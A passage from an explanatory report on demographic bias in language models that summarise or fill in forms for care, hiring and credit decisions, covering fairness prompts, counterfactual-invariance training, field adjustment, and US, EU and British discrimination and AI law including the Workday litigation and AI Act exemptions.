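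Adding a fairness instruction is the easiest repair, since it takes only a few lines in the prompt. Huijzer and Chen tested several in their decision task. In one, they told the model that answers must be the same regardless of age, name, gender or ethnicity. In others, they told it that a biased answer could harm someone's life and career, or that it was an expert in unbiased decisions. The most effective instruction combined the equality rules, the expert role and a direction to identify the relevant facts before deciding. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average, so a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 7.

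On average, the instructions reduced the gap by 14.6% when the prompt stated someone's sex and background, but by 8.9% when a name only hinted at them. In English, every instruction reduced the gap for GPT-4o, but not every one did so for GPT-3.5. A council would therefore need to repeat the test after changing models.

The 27% applies only to decisions. Huijzer and Chen gave similar instructions for summaries but did not report the results, because they had found hardly any bias in the summaries. Their study therefore can't show whether an instruction would help a model such as Gemma, which summarised men's and women's care notes differently. An instruction to ignore age and sex might also make a model leave them out where they matter.

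Asking the model to explain its verdict is no more dependable as a repair. Tan and colleagues compared prompts with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence reason before the verdict. With the request, the average gap between groups rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points when models scored résumés, and from 6.5 to 7.2 when they compared two at a time. The gap narrowed for some models and widened for others, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant.

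### Training for equal answers

A developer can instead train the model to treat matched requests alike. This is difficult because ordinary training can make the model treat them less alike. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a second "reward" model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this made a small Qwen model more helpful but widened the differences between demographic groups. This was partly because the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the request described a white person or a man.

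The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in race or sex. They labelled each pair by whether that difference should change the answer, and applied the new training only where it should not. A reward model learns only to rank answers to the same request, so it might score every answer about Mrs Smith one point lower than every answer about Mr Smith and still rank the answers to each request correctly. A difference between the average scores for the two requests could therefore reflect that offset rather than worse answers.

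Their best method compares the two sets of answers under the same request. Let *x* be a request about Mrs Smith and *x′* the same request about Mr Smith, with *y* and *y′* as the model's answers. The function τ rewrites an answer for the other person, for example by changing "he" to "she", and *r* is the score. Training penalises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(E[r(x,y)]-E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2+\frac{1}{2}\Big(E[r(x',y')]-E[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

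The first term compares the average scores of two sets of answers to Mrs Smith's request, her own and those given to Mr Smith, reworded for a woman. If her own answers average 7 and his reworded answers average 8, the gap of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty. The second term makes the same comparison for Mr Smith's request. Any fixed amount that the reward model adds or subtracts for a request cancels out, because both scores in each term are for the same request.

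This method kept most of the gain in helpfulness and got the best marks for equal treatment from three language models used as judges. But the differences still grew during training with every method tested, only more slowly. One alternative, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both requests, did well on yes-or-no questions but noticeably worse on written answers. A developer who tested only yes-or-no decisions could therefore miss differences in summaries.

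When the training data also included requests where race or sex mattered, the quality of those answers did not suffer. This is an advantage over deletion, which removes the attribute even where it matters. Someone must still decide which requests those are, and the researchers acknowledge that people will disagree. The experiments covered only one small model, two sexes and two racial groups, and did not include filling in forms. Most councils and employers rent a finished model, so they would have to rely on its developer to do the training.

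### Adjusting a field instead of deleting it

An organisation can also leave the model alone and change the field it produces. Sharma proposes this for fields that reveal group membership but also help to predict something useful. A second model calculates a correction for each person from their other fields and adds it to the original value:

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x + g(\text{other fields})$$

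The organisation trains the function *g* to reduce the field's proxy capacity, with a penalty for large corrections. It needs people's protected attributes to train *g* but not to apply the correction. In simulations, the correction cut proxy capacity by 35% to 72%. For fields that were both strong proxies and useful predictors, it preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting the field would have lost.

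Sharma also tried the adjustment on Californian census data, using education to help predict income. People who described their race as "some other race" made up about 12% of the dataset but 29% of those with the least schooling. One version of the adjustment reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of education's contribution to accuracy. That contribution was small, since deleting education lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

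This makes some sense for a lender whose statistical model weighs dozens of fields together. It works badly with a written rule, because the adjusted value is no longer a fact about the person. Suppose a job requires a secondary-school diploma and the adjuster lowers an applicant's education below that level because of her occupation and working hours. An employer applying the rule would reject her for lacking a diploma she has. Two people with the same diploma could also get different results, and the employer would struggle to explain why.

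The adjuster would not help the women in the home-care example either, because their severity field has almost no proxy capacity to reduce. The council has to correct the wrong values or have someone reassess the women's needs.

Sharma mentions a simpler adjustment that suits rules much better. A long credit history can reveal that someone is old, so a lender could cap the recorded length. An employer could do the same with experience. If a rule requires five years, the form's highest option can be "five or more". A 75-year-old with 50 years of experience would then have the same value as a 30-year-old with six, and the rule would reach the same decisions as before. If the employer later wanted to reward longer experience, it would have to change the form, and someone could then ask what the extra years would reveal.

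## How discrimination law treats proxies

An employer can choose to cap its experience field at "five or more", but discrimination law sometimes requires it to. American, EU and British law all recognise two kinds of claim. The first is that someone treated a person worse because of a protected attribute, which American lawyers call disparate treatment and European lawyers call direct discrimination. The second is that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, which American lawyers call disparate impact and European lawyers call indirect discrimination.

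### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in Europe differ mainly over intent. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that disparate treatment requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found that it had discriminated against him because of his sex.

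An employer can almost never justify direct discrimination. The main exception is direct age discrimination, which an employer can sometimes justify. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

Disparate impact claims are easier to defend against. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes. The applicant first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a group. The employer can then reply that the practice is a business necessity, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Under European law, the similar test is whether the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

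### An employer's leadership field

The home-care example also works for hiring, which all three legal systems cover. Suppose a model reads each applicant's reference and enters "leadership: strong" or "leadership: some", and the employer's rule invites everyone with "strong" to an interview. As in the home-care example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 400 of each deserve "strong", and the model enters it for 380 of those men and 340 of those women.

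Anna Reed is one of the 60 women who wrongly miss out. A tester runs her reference through the model 20 times, and the model enters "strong" three times. When the tester changes "Ms" to "Mr" and "she" to "he", the model enters "strong" 18 times out of 20.

The rule would also have rejected a man with "some" in that field, so the difference arose earlier, when the model filled in the field. The model is not a legal person, so Reed would have to sue the employer, which chose the model and rejected her because of its answer.

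In British or EU law, Reed would have a fairly good claim of direct discrimination. Courts often ask whether the person would have fared better but for the protected attribute, and the repeated runs come close to showing that Reed would have. The attribute must also have had a significant influence on the result, rather than being part of the background. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with *B v A*, in which a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed a man, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship. Reed's employer would struggle to argue that her sex was only background, because the field changed when her sex was changed.

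An American disparate-treatment claim would be harder because nobody at the company meant to disadvantage women, and neither the prompt nor the rule mentions sex. Reed could argue that a system whose answer depends on "Ms" classifies people by sex, whatever its owner intended, but American courts have not settled this.

Her case might be stronger if the employer had seen the swap test results and kept using the model. The employer could still cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case in which the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will hurt women is different from adopting it for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because *Feeney* concerned a preference for veterans of either sex, whereas this model reacts to sex itself. This uncertainty gives American employers an unfortunate reason not to run the test.

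### The rule, the model or the pipeline

A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, but Title VII normally requires the applicant to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. Reed's choice of which practice to challenge could therefore decide the case.

The employer will probably win if she challenges the rule, because it can reply that the job requires leadership. If she challenges the extraction step instead, the employer has to explain why it needs a model that records the same reference differently for a woman. She could also propose an alternative, such as deleting titles and pronouns before the model reads the references. According to Sharma, some people argue that lenders needn't adopt a less discriminatory model if it is less accurate. That argument wouldn't help this employer, because this change should make the leadership field more accurate.

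If she challenged the whole pipeline, her statistical evidence would be weak, because inviting 38% of the men and 34% of the women passes the four-fifths test, as in the care example. Title VII also allows such a challenge only if the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, and they are easy to separate when the employer keeps every reference and form.

A good overall result would not excuse a biased step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to eliminate candidates for promotion, then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate did not excuse the test's effect on the Black candidates it had eliminated.

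British law helps applicants who can't explain what a model is doing. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority-ethnic civil servants failed a promotion test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they did not have to prove the reason for the difference. An applicant could make the same argument about a field that the model fills in less favourably for women.

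British courts treat direct and indirect discrimination as mutually exclusive, however, so the cause can still determine which claim succeeds. The claim is direct if the title "Ms" changes the model's output, but indirect if the change comes from referees calling women "supportive" and men "decisive", because the practice is then neutral on its face. The employer can try to justify a practice that discriminates indirectly. A swap test that changes only titles and pronouns would help tell the two apart.

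### When a proxy counts

"Ms" is an obvious sign of sex, but most disputes about proxies concern less direct clues, such as postcodes. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, meaning how well a value reveals the protected attribute, from proxy use, meaning whether the value leads to worse treatment. A face-recognition system might be able to detect skin colour without using it against anyone. There is much less agreement about what else is required for a proxy to be unlawful.

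On the narrowest view, proxy discrimination covers only the deliberate use of a stand-in for a protected attribute. American lawyers traditionally used the term this way, for practices such as redlining, in which companies refused services to neighbourhoods because of their racial or ethnic make-up. Reed's leadership field would be lawful on this view.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz also count unintentional proxies. Weerts and colleagues explain that Prince and Schwarcz's test is whether a value predicts the outcome because the protected attribute does. For example, an insurer might find that members of a support group for Huntington's disease have higher medical costs. Membership predicts those costs because of the genetic mutation that causes the disease, so it is a proxy for the mutation.

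Suppose education gives people larger vocabularies and also makes them less likely to be religious. A hiring program that rewards vocabulary would then disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary would predict applicants' qualifications because it reflects their education, whatever their religion, so Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary indirect discrimination rather than proxy discrimination.

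According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve uses a similar definition. Sharma objects that it makes whether something counts as a proxy depend on what the model is predicting. The definition is also awkward to apply to a written rule, which doesn't predict anything. Reed's employer, for example, requires "strong" because someone decided it should. The definition fits better when the language model guesses a value. If it enters "lives alone: yes" for Mrs Smith only because she is a woman of 87, that field just restates her age and sex.

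EU and British courts treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination only when the proxy is inseparable from the protected attribute, as pregnancy is from sex. In *Maruko* (2008), the Court of Justice treated marriage as a similar proxy for sexual orientation where same-sex couples could not marry. British judges require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute. The swimming pool's policy met this test because only men lost out, even though most men were unaffected.

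The EU court does not always require a proxy to match a protected attribute exactly. In *WABE* (2021), it held that banning all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination, but that banning only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require them. A few people affected by such a ban might be wearing political signs instead. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, the court refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin.

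Weerts and colleagues infer from these cases that the attribute must determine the proxy in some way, and that a statistical association is not enough. No court has spelled out this principle. In their example, American census data from 1994, 2,328 of the 2,331 people listed as "wife" were women. The word itself depends on sex, so the link is clear. All 23 people from Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this as an inseparable link, because the sample is tiny and people born in one country can belong to different ethnic groups. A statistical test such as Sharma's can therefore flag a field that would not support a direct-discrimination claim.

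Two fields can also together become inseparable from a protected attribute, as attendance at a school that once admitted only boys and an age above a certain limit do with sex. Courts have not yet decided how complicated such a combination can be.

"Ms" would pass the inseparability test, but the leadership field would fail it because hundreds of men also have the value "some". Reed's lawyers would therefore need evidence of the model's input as well as its output, which a form alone doesn't provide.

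Preprocessing can also turn an apparently direct discrimination claim into an indirect one. In Europe, rejecting a woman because she took maternity leave would probably be direct sex discrimination. If the model reduces her leave to "longest gap: 13 months", a rule that rejects her for the length of the gap also rejects men with similar gaps from illness or unemployment. The employer can then argue that the rule is neutral and try to justify it, although a court might still consider the reason for her gap.

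Some American states have written broader rules. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. They also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence, which gives employers some reason to test. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

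These are the likely answers for four values, assuming that nobody chose them in order to discriminate:

| Value | Deliberate proxy | Inseparable from sex | Closely correlated with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Reason for gap: maternity leave" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Longest gap: 13 months" | No | No | Possibly |
| "Leadership: some" | No | No | No |

Even the broadest definition of a proxy doesn't cover the leadership field, because men and women receive each value at nearly the same overall rate. A disparate-impact claim could still help Reed, because it doesn't require the field to be a proxy.

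A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers that use outside consumer data, such as shopping habits, or models based on those data. Its test is whether the data both correlate with a protected attribute and produce a disproportionately bad result for people with that attribute. The insurer has a defence if the result reflects a reasonable connection with insurance costs. An insurer that used a language model to turn such data into a risk category would therefore need to check both the category's correlation with protected attributes and its effect on people who have them.

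### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on such liability. It also revoked presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's regulations on discrimination by federally funded organisations, and directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides similar state rules.

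The order describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That is an exaggeration, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* points out. An executive order also can't repeal a statute, so Reed could still bring her own disparate-impact claim under Title VII even if the EEOC declined to pursue it.

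Credit law has changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and for decades its implementing regulation recognised an "effects test". Under this test, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a practice could be unlawful without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026.

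The CFPB bases its case against disparate-impact liability in credit mainly on the wording of the statute. In its final rule in the Federal Register, it notes that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact in laws that refer to the consequences of an action. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "adversely affect" someone's position at work, while the credit statute forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes. The CFPB also worries that lenders would start considering race or sex to avoid liability.

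Opponents point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages and similar transactions doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only disparate treatment were unlawful. The exemptions in the credit statute, such as one that lets lenders ask about marital status for certain purposes, make sense without disparate-impact liability.

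This is a serious argument, but the CFPB accepts that the Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Several groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, have sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well agree with the CFPB.

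The change matters for a lender whose model turns an applicant's letter into a risk score. In the automated search for hidden influences, Gemma approved formally written loan applications more often than informal ones. If such a pattern disproportionately excluded people from one country, they could previously have relied on the effects test, but would now have to argue disparate treatment under the credit statute. Supporters of the new rule told the CFPB that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that intentionally uses a proxy. The ban would not help applicants whom the model disadvantaged by accident.

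Disparate-impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. A mortgage applicant may therefore have a claim that a car-loan applicant in the same state lacks.

The argument about race-conscious decisions also affects attempts to correct a biased system. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The CFPB cited the case when restricting special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. An earlier employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), is closer to the problem of a biased test. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city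 lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable.

Deleting "Ms" and "Mr" from everyone's reference before the model reads it seems safe under these decisions, because it treats all applicants alike. Adding a point to every woman's leadership score would be much riskier. Sharma's adjuster falls in between, since it uses people's race or sex during training but not when it changes their fields. The Supreme Court did not consider that distinction in *Students for Fair Admissions* or *Ricci*.

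### Workday and the software vendor

Reed might also sue the company that supplied the model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the main American case testing such a claim, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday argues that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions.

Judge Rita Lin was concerned about the consequences of that argument. O'Hagan's *Can AI Discriminate?* reports that before a 2024 hearing, she asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly supplied a tool that excluded graduates of historically Black colleges and the employer didn't know about the exclusion. Perhaps nobody would be liable if the vendor wasn't covered and the employer had no discriminatory intent.

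In July 2024, the judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

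The agency argument is stronger for a tool that ranks or rejects people than for one that only fills in a form. Reed's employer wrote the rule and could argue that it delegated only clerical work. But if the rule always follows the leadership field and nobody checks the reference, the model's answer determines who gets an interview, and a court could reasonably treat that answer as part of the selection.

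California law may reach vendors more directly. In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday could be liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. The ruling also let one applicant pursue allegations that the software used medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. These decisions let the claims proceed but don't establish that Workday discriminated.

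Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts read the statute the same way, HR Dive reports. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and the plaintiffs want to bring other claims on behalf of much larger groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse the others. Workday says that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data don't include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

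Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most job applications end that way with or without AI. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants would be more useful, and a swap test for age would be better still.

A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

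### The public sector equality duty

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by employers, service providers and public authorities. Its public sector equality duty also requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, whether or not anyone has proved discrimination. A council must therefore consider how a system would affect discrimination and equality of opportunity before adopting it, and keep those effects under review while using it.

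The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned a police force's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

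By the same reasoning, a council that bought a model to summarise care notes could not rely on the supplier's assurance that the model was fair. It could check by running a swap test on local notes, although the duty does not prescribe a method. If the test found a problem, the council would have to take the result seriously when deciding whether to keep using the model.

The duty is central to the equality part of *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, Open Rights Group's legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson signed it on 22 February 2026. They call it "unacceptable" to introduce the tools when the Home Office knew from its own evaluation that its tests for bias were insufficient.

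The barristers argue that the equality duty required the Home Office to investigate whether the tools were more accurate for some groups than for others. They also think ordinary public law required it to assess the risk of discrimination before adopting the tools. Because the department had not published its equality impact assessment, they say they "cannot be satisfied" that it met the equality duty. They do not say that it broke the duty, and an adequate assessment could answer part of their criticism.

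The Home Office says that the tools don't replace any part of the decision and that the pilot found no effect on decision quality. When it declined to release its equality assessment in July 2025, it said the tools were at an early stage. The barristers object that the pilot seems to have measured quality mainly by comparing how many decisions reached the same outcome with and without the tools. Such a comparison could miss a summary that left out a woman's account of persecution, especially if errors in other cases pushed outcomes in the opposite direction.

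An asylum applicant would struggle to bring her own discrimination claim over such an omission. According to the opinion, many provisions of the Equality Act don't apply in immigration cases, and the Home Office doesn't show applicants their summaries. She could complain that the official had overlooked important evidence, but only if she discovered that the summary had left it out.

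## When AI and data protection rules reach a preprocessing tool

Discrimination claims usually begin after a decision has hurt someone. AI and data protection laws can require bias checks, notices or human review beforehand, but many of these laws cover only systems that make or strongly influence decisions. A company that sells a preprocessing tool can therefore argue that its product is merely clerical and so not covered.

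That argument applies better to some tools than to others. Suppose a council uses three tools on Mrs Smith's file. A parser turns a scanned PDF into plain text, a summariser shortens her note for a caseworker, and an extractor reads the note and enters "mobility: severe limitation" for the points rule.

### The EU's exemptions for clerical tools

Mrs Smith lives in London, where the EU's AI Act doesn't apply, but a council in Dublin or Lyon would have to work out whether its tools were "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as evaluating eligibility for essential public services, filtering job applications and helping officials examine asylum claims. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people,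 so it doesn't cover the points rule, and the language model is the only part of the pipeline it could cover.

Article 6(3) exempts some tools whose use is on the list. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, requires a tool to meet only one of four conditions. Two are relevant here: performing "a narrow procedural task" and performing "a preparatory task to an assessment". The others cover tools that improve finished human work or look for patterns in past decisions. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data" as an example of a narrow procedural task. Read literally, that describes the extractor, which turns a care note into a form.

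The exemption is much narrower in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A tool loses it if the tool makes a "value judgement" about data relevant to the decision, for example by attributing a score. Choosing between "some" and "severe" is a judgement about Mrs Smith's health, and the rule immediately converts it into 2 or 4 points.

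Profiling could also make the extractor high-risk, because Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk, however clerical the task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health or performance at work. Rating Mrs Smith's mobility seems to fit that definition, while copying her date of birth doesn't. The Commission says that simply classifying people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling. A council could therefore change its legal position by changing the form, since a field that records whether the note mentions a wheelchair is much easier to defend as clerical than one that rates severity.

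Splitting the work between several tools doesn't exempt them either. Under the draft guidelines, authorities assess "split architectures" as a whole, so a summariser and an extractor that together influence an eligibility decision count as one system. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case. An extractor that supplies every value in a points rule seems unlikely to meet that condition.

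The parser has a much better case for exemption. One of the Commission's examples of an exempt tool converts scanned visa documents into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. That tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents or labelled them as more or less useful.

The summariser falls between the two. The draft guidelines treat these tools differently, although some of them do similar work:

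| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Scores how well CVs match a job | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt |
| Answers the official's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
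| Highlights word-for-word differences between two asylum statements | Exempt |
| Identifies differences that bear on an asylum seeker's credibility | High-risk |
| Prioritises people for home care | High-risk |

Medical summaries are exempt only if the official reviews the relevant information in the original reports. A tool that transcribes and summarises a benefits interview is exempt only if the official was present and can check the summary. But the Commission also warns that a provider can't escape the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". These positions are hard to reconcile, because without the human check, a summary that an official bases a decision on would plainly influence the outcome. A written instruction to read the reports also doesn't show that officials read them.

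Asylum summaries are exempt if they are "neutral". A tool isn't neutral if it adds something the applicant didn't say, assesses credibility or links the statements to the law, but leaving something out isn't on that list. Gemma did none of the listed things when it reduced a woman's three diagnoses to "health complications". A regulator could still decide that a summariser isn't neutral if it drops such details more often for women, but someone would first have to test whether it does.

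Normalisation raises a similar difficulty. The Commission says that classifying degrees into standard categories "without applying evaluative weight" may be preparatory. The Flemish résumé pipeline classifies degrees this way, using five education levels. If recruiters only search the resulting database, an exemption seems reasonable. But if a rule rejects everyone below Master, a German engineer whose Diplom becomes "None" is rejected because of the normalisation. The draft guidelines cover this case, since they count analysis that influences access to later stages as filtering. The same lookup table could therefore be exempt for one employer and part of a high-risk system for another.

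### Who decides, and from when

The provider decides whether its tool is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the tool in a public EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, removed the requirement to include a short summary of the provider's reasons in the database entry, so a council checking the entry can see which exemption a vendor claims but not the reasons for the claim.

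The provider also does not have to measure the tool's effects before claiming an exemption. According to the Commission, the provider does not have to assess risk separately from the conditions in Article 6(3), but it must interpret those conditions narrowly. A company could therefore exempt a summariser based on its intended purpose without running a swap test.

Many councils would build their own extractor by prompting a general-purpose model. Under Article 25, an organisation that adapts a general system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original company normally has to help by sharing documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

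None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared by then. Systems in use before the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys an extractor in November 2027 might therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Replacing the extractor's language model could well count as a significant change, which would give the employer a reason to keep an old one.

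The draft guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even then, only the EU's courts could settle what Article 6(3) means.

### New York City's "simplified output"

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, but it is already in force. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes the law as covering tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" that substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

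The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) further defines simplified output. The term includes "assigning a skill or trait to a candidate", which is what the model does when it enters "leadership: some" for Anna Reed. It excludes the output of tools that "translate or transcribe existing text", such as software that converts a PDF résumé. The definition doesn't mention summaries. A summary probably isn't a prediction or classification unless it rates the candidate, so an ordinary summariser seems to fall outside the law.

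The law also applies only if the employer considers nothing but the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Reed's employer invites everyone with "leadership: strong" and nobody else, so it needs an audit. If it instead gave equal weight to leadership and four facts from the application form, leadership would no longer outweigh every other criterion, and the employer could argue that it needed no audit. The leadership field could still determine who got an interview, just as Mrs Smith lost her home care because of a single field, although all three fields carried the same points.

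The audit would do little for Reed in any case, because it requires impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The employer would publish a ratio of 0.895 for men and women and keep using the tool, because the rule sets no minimum. One of the department's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The audit must also use real applicants' data if there is enough, and may use test data only if there isn't. Unlike the audit, a swap test would reveal the 60 women who wrongly missed out, but the employer could run one only in addition to the required audit.

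### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither version is in force in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), the replacement drops the broader governance framework and focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

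The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts narrow procedural tasks, provided they do not "generate a prediction or inference about a consumer" or materially influence an important decision. The parser should qualify for this exemption, but the extractor should fail both conditions if it infers a severity rating and the rule then acts on it.

A separate exemption covers tools that summarise, organise or present information "for human review", provided they don't also produce a score, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that goes straight into a second prompt isn't for human review, so the exemption doesn't cover it. The exemption is harder to rule out when the summary goes to a person but leaves out something important. A lawyer for the applicant could argue that deciding what matters in a file is itself an inference.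 The vendor would reply that every summary involves such choices, so on that reading the exemption would cover nothing.

Mayer Brown (2026) explains that an output "materially influences" a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor. A tester can check both parts by changing "severe" to "some" on real forms and counting how many people become ineligible. A council with few borderline applicants could find that the field rarely changed an outcome, but the law would still cover the people whose outcomes did change.

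California's regulations on automated decision-making, made under its consumer privacy law, give businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. Among other duties, these businesses must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations are separate from California's rules on employment discrimination. They apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public council.

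California's rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or nearly does. ZwillGen says the definition excludes systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Reed's employer would be covered if its rule sent rejections automatically. It would probably fall outside the rules if a recruiter read every reference before deciding, but not if the recruiter only looked at the completed form and clicked "approve", because nothing in the form would let the recruiter notice the mistake.

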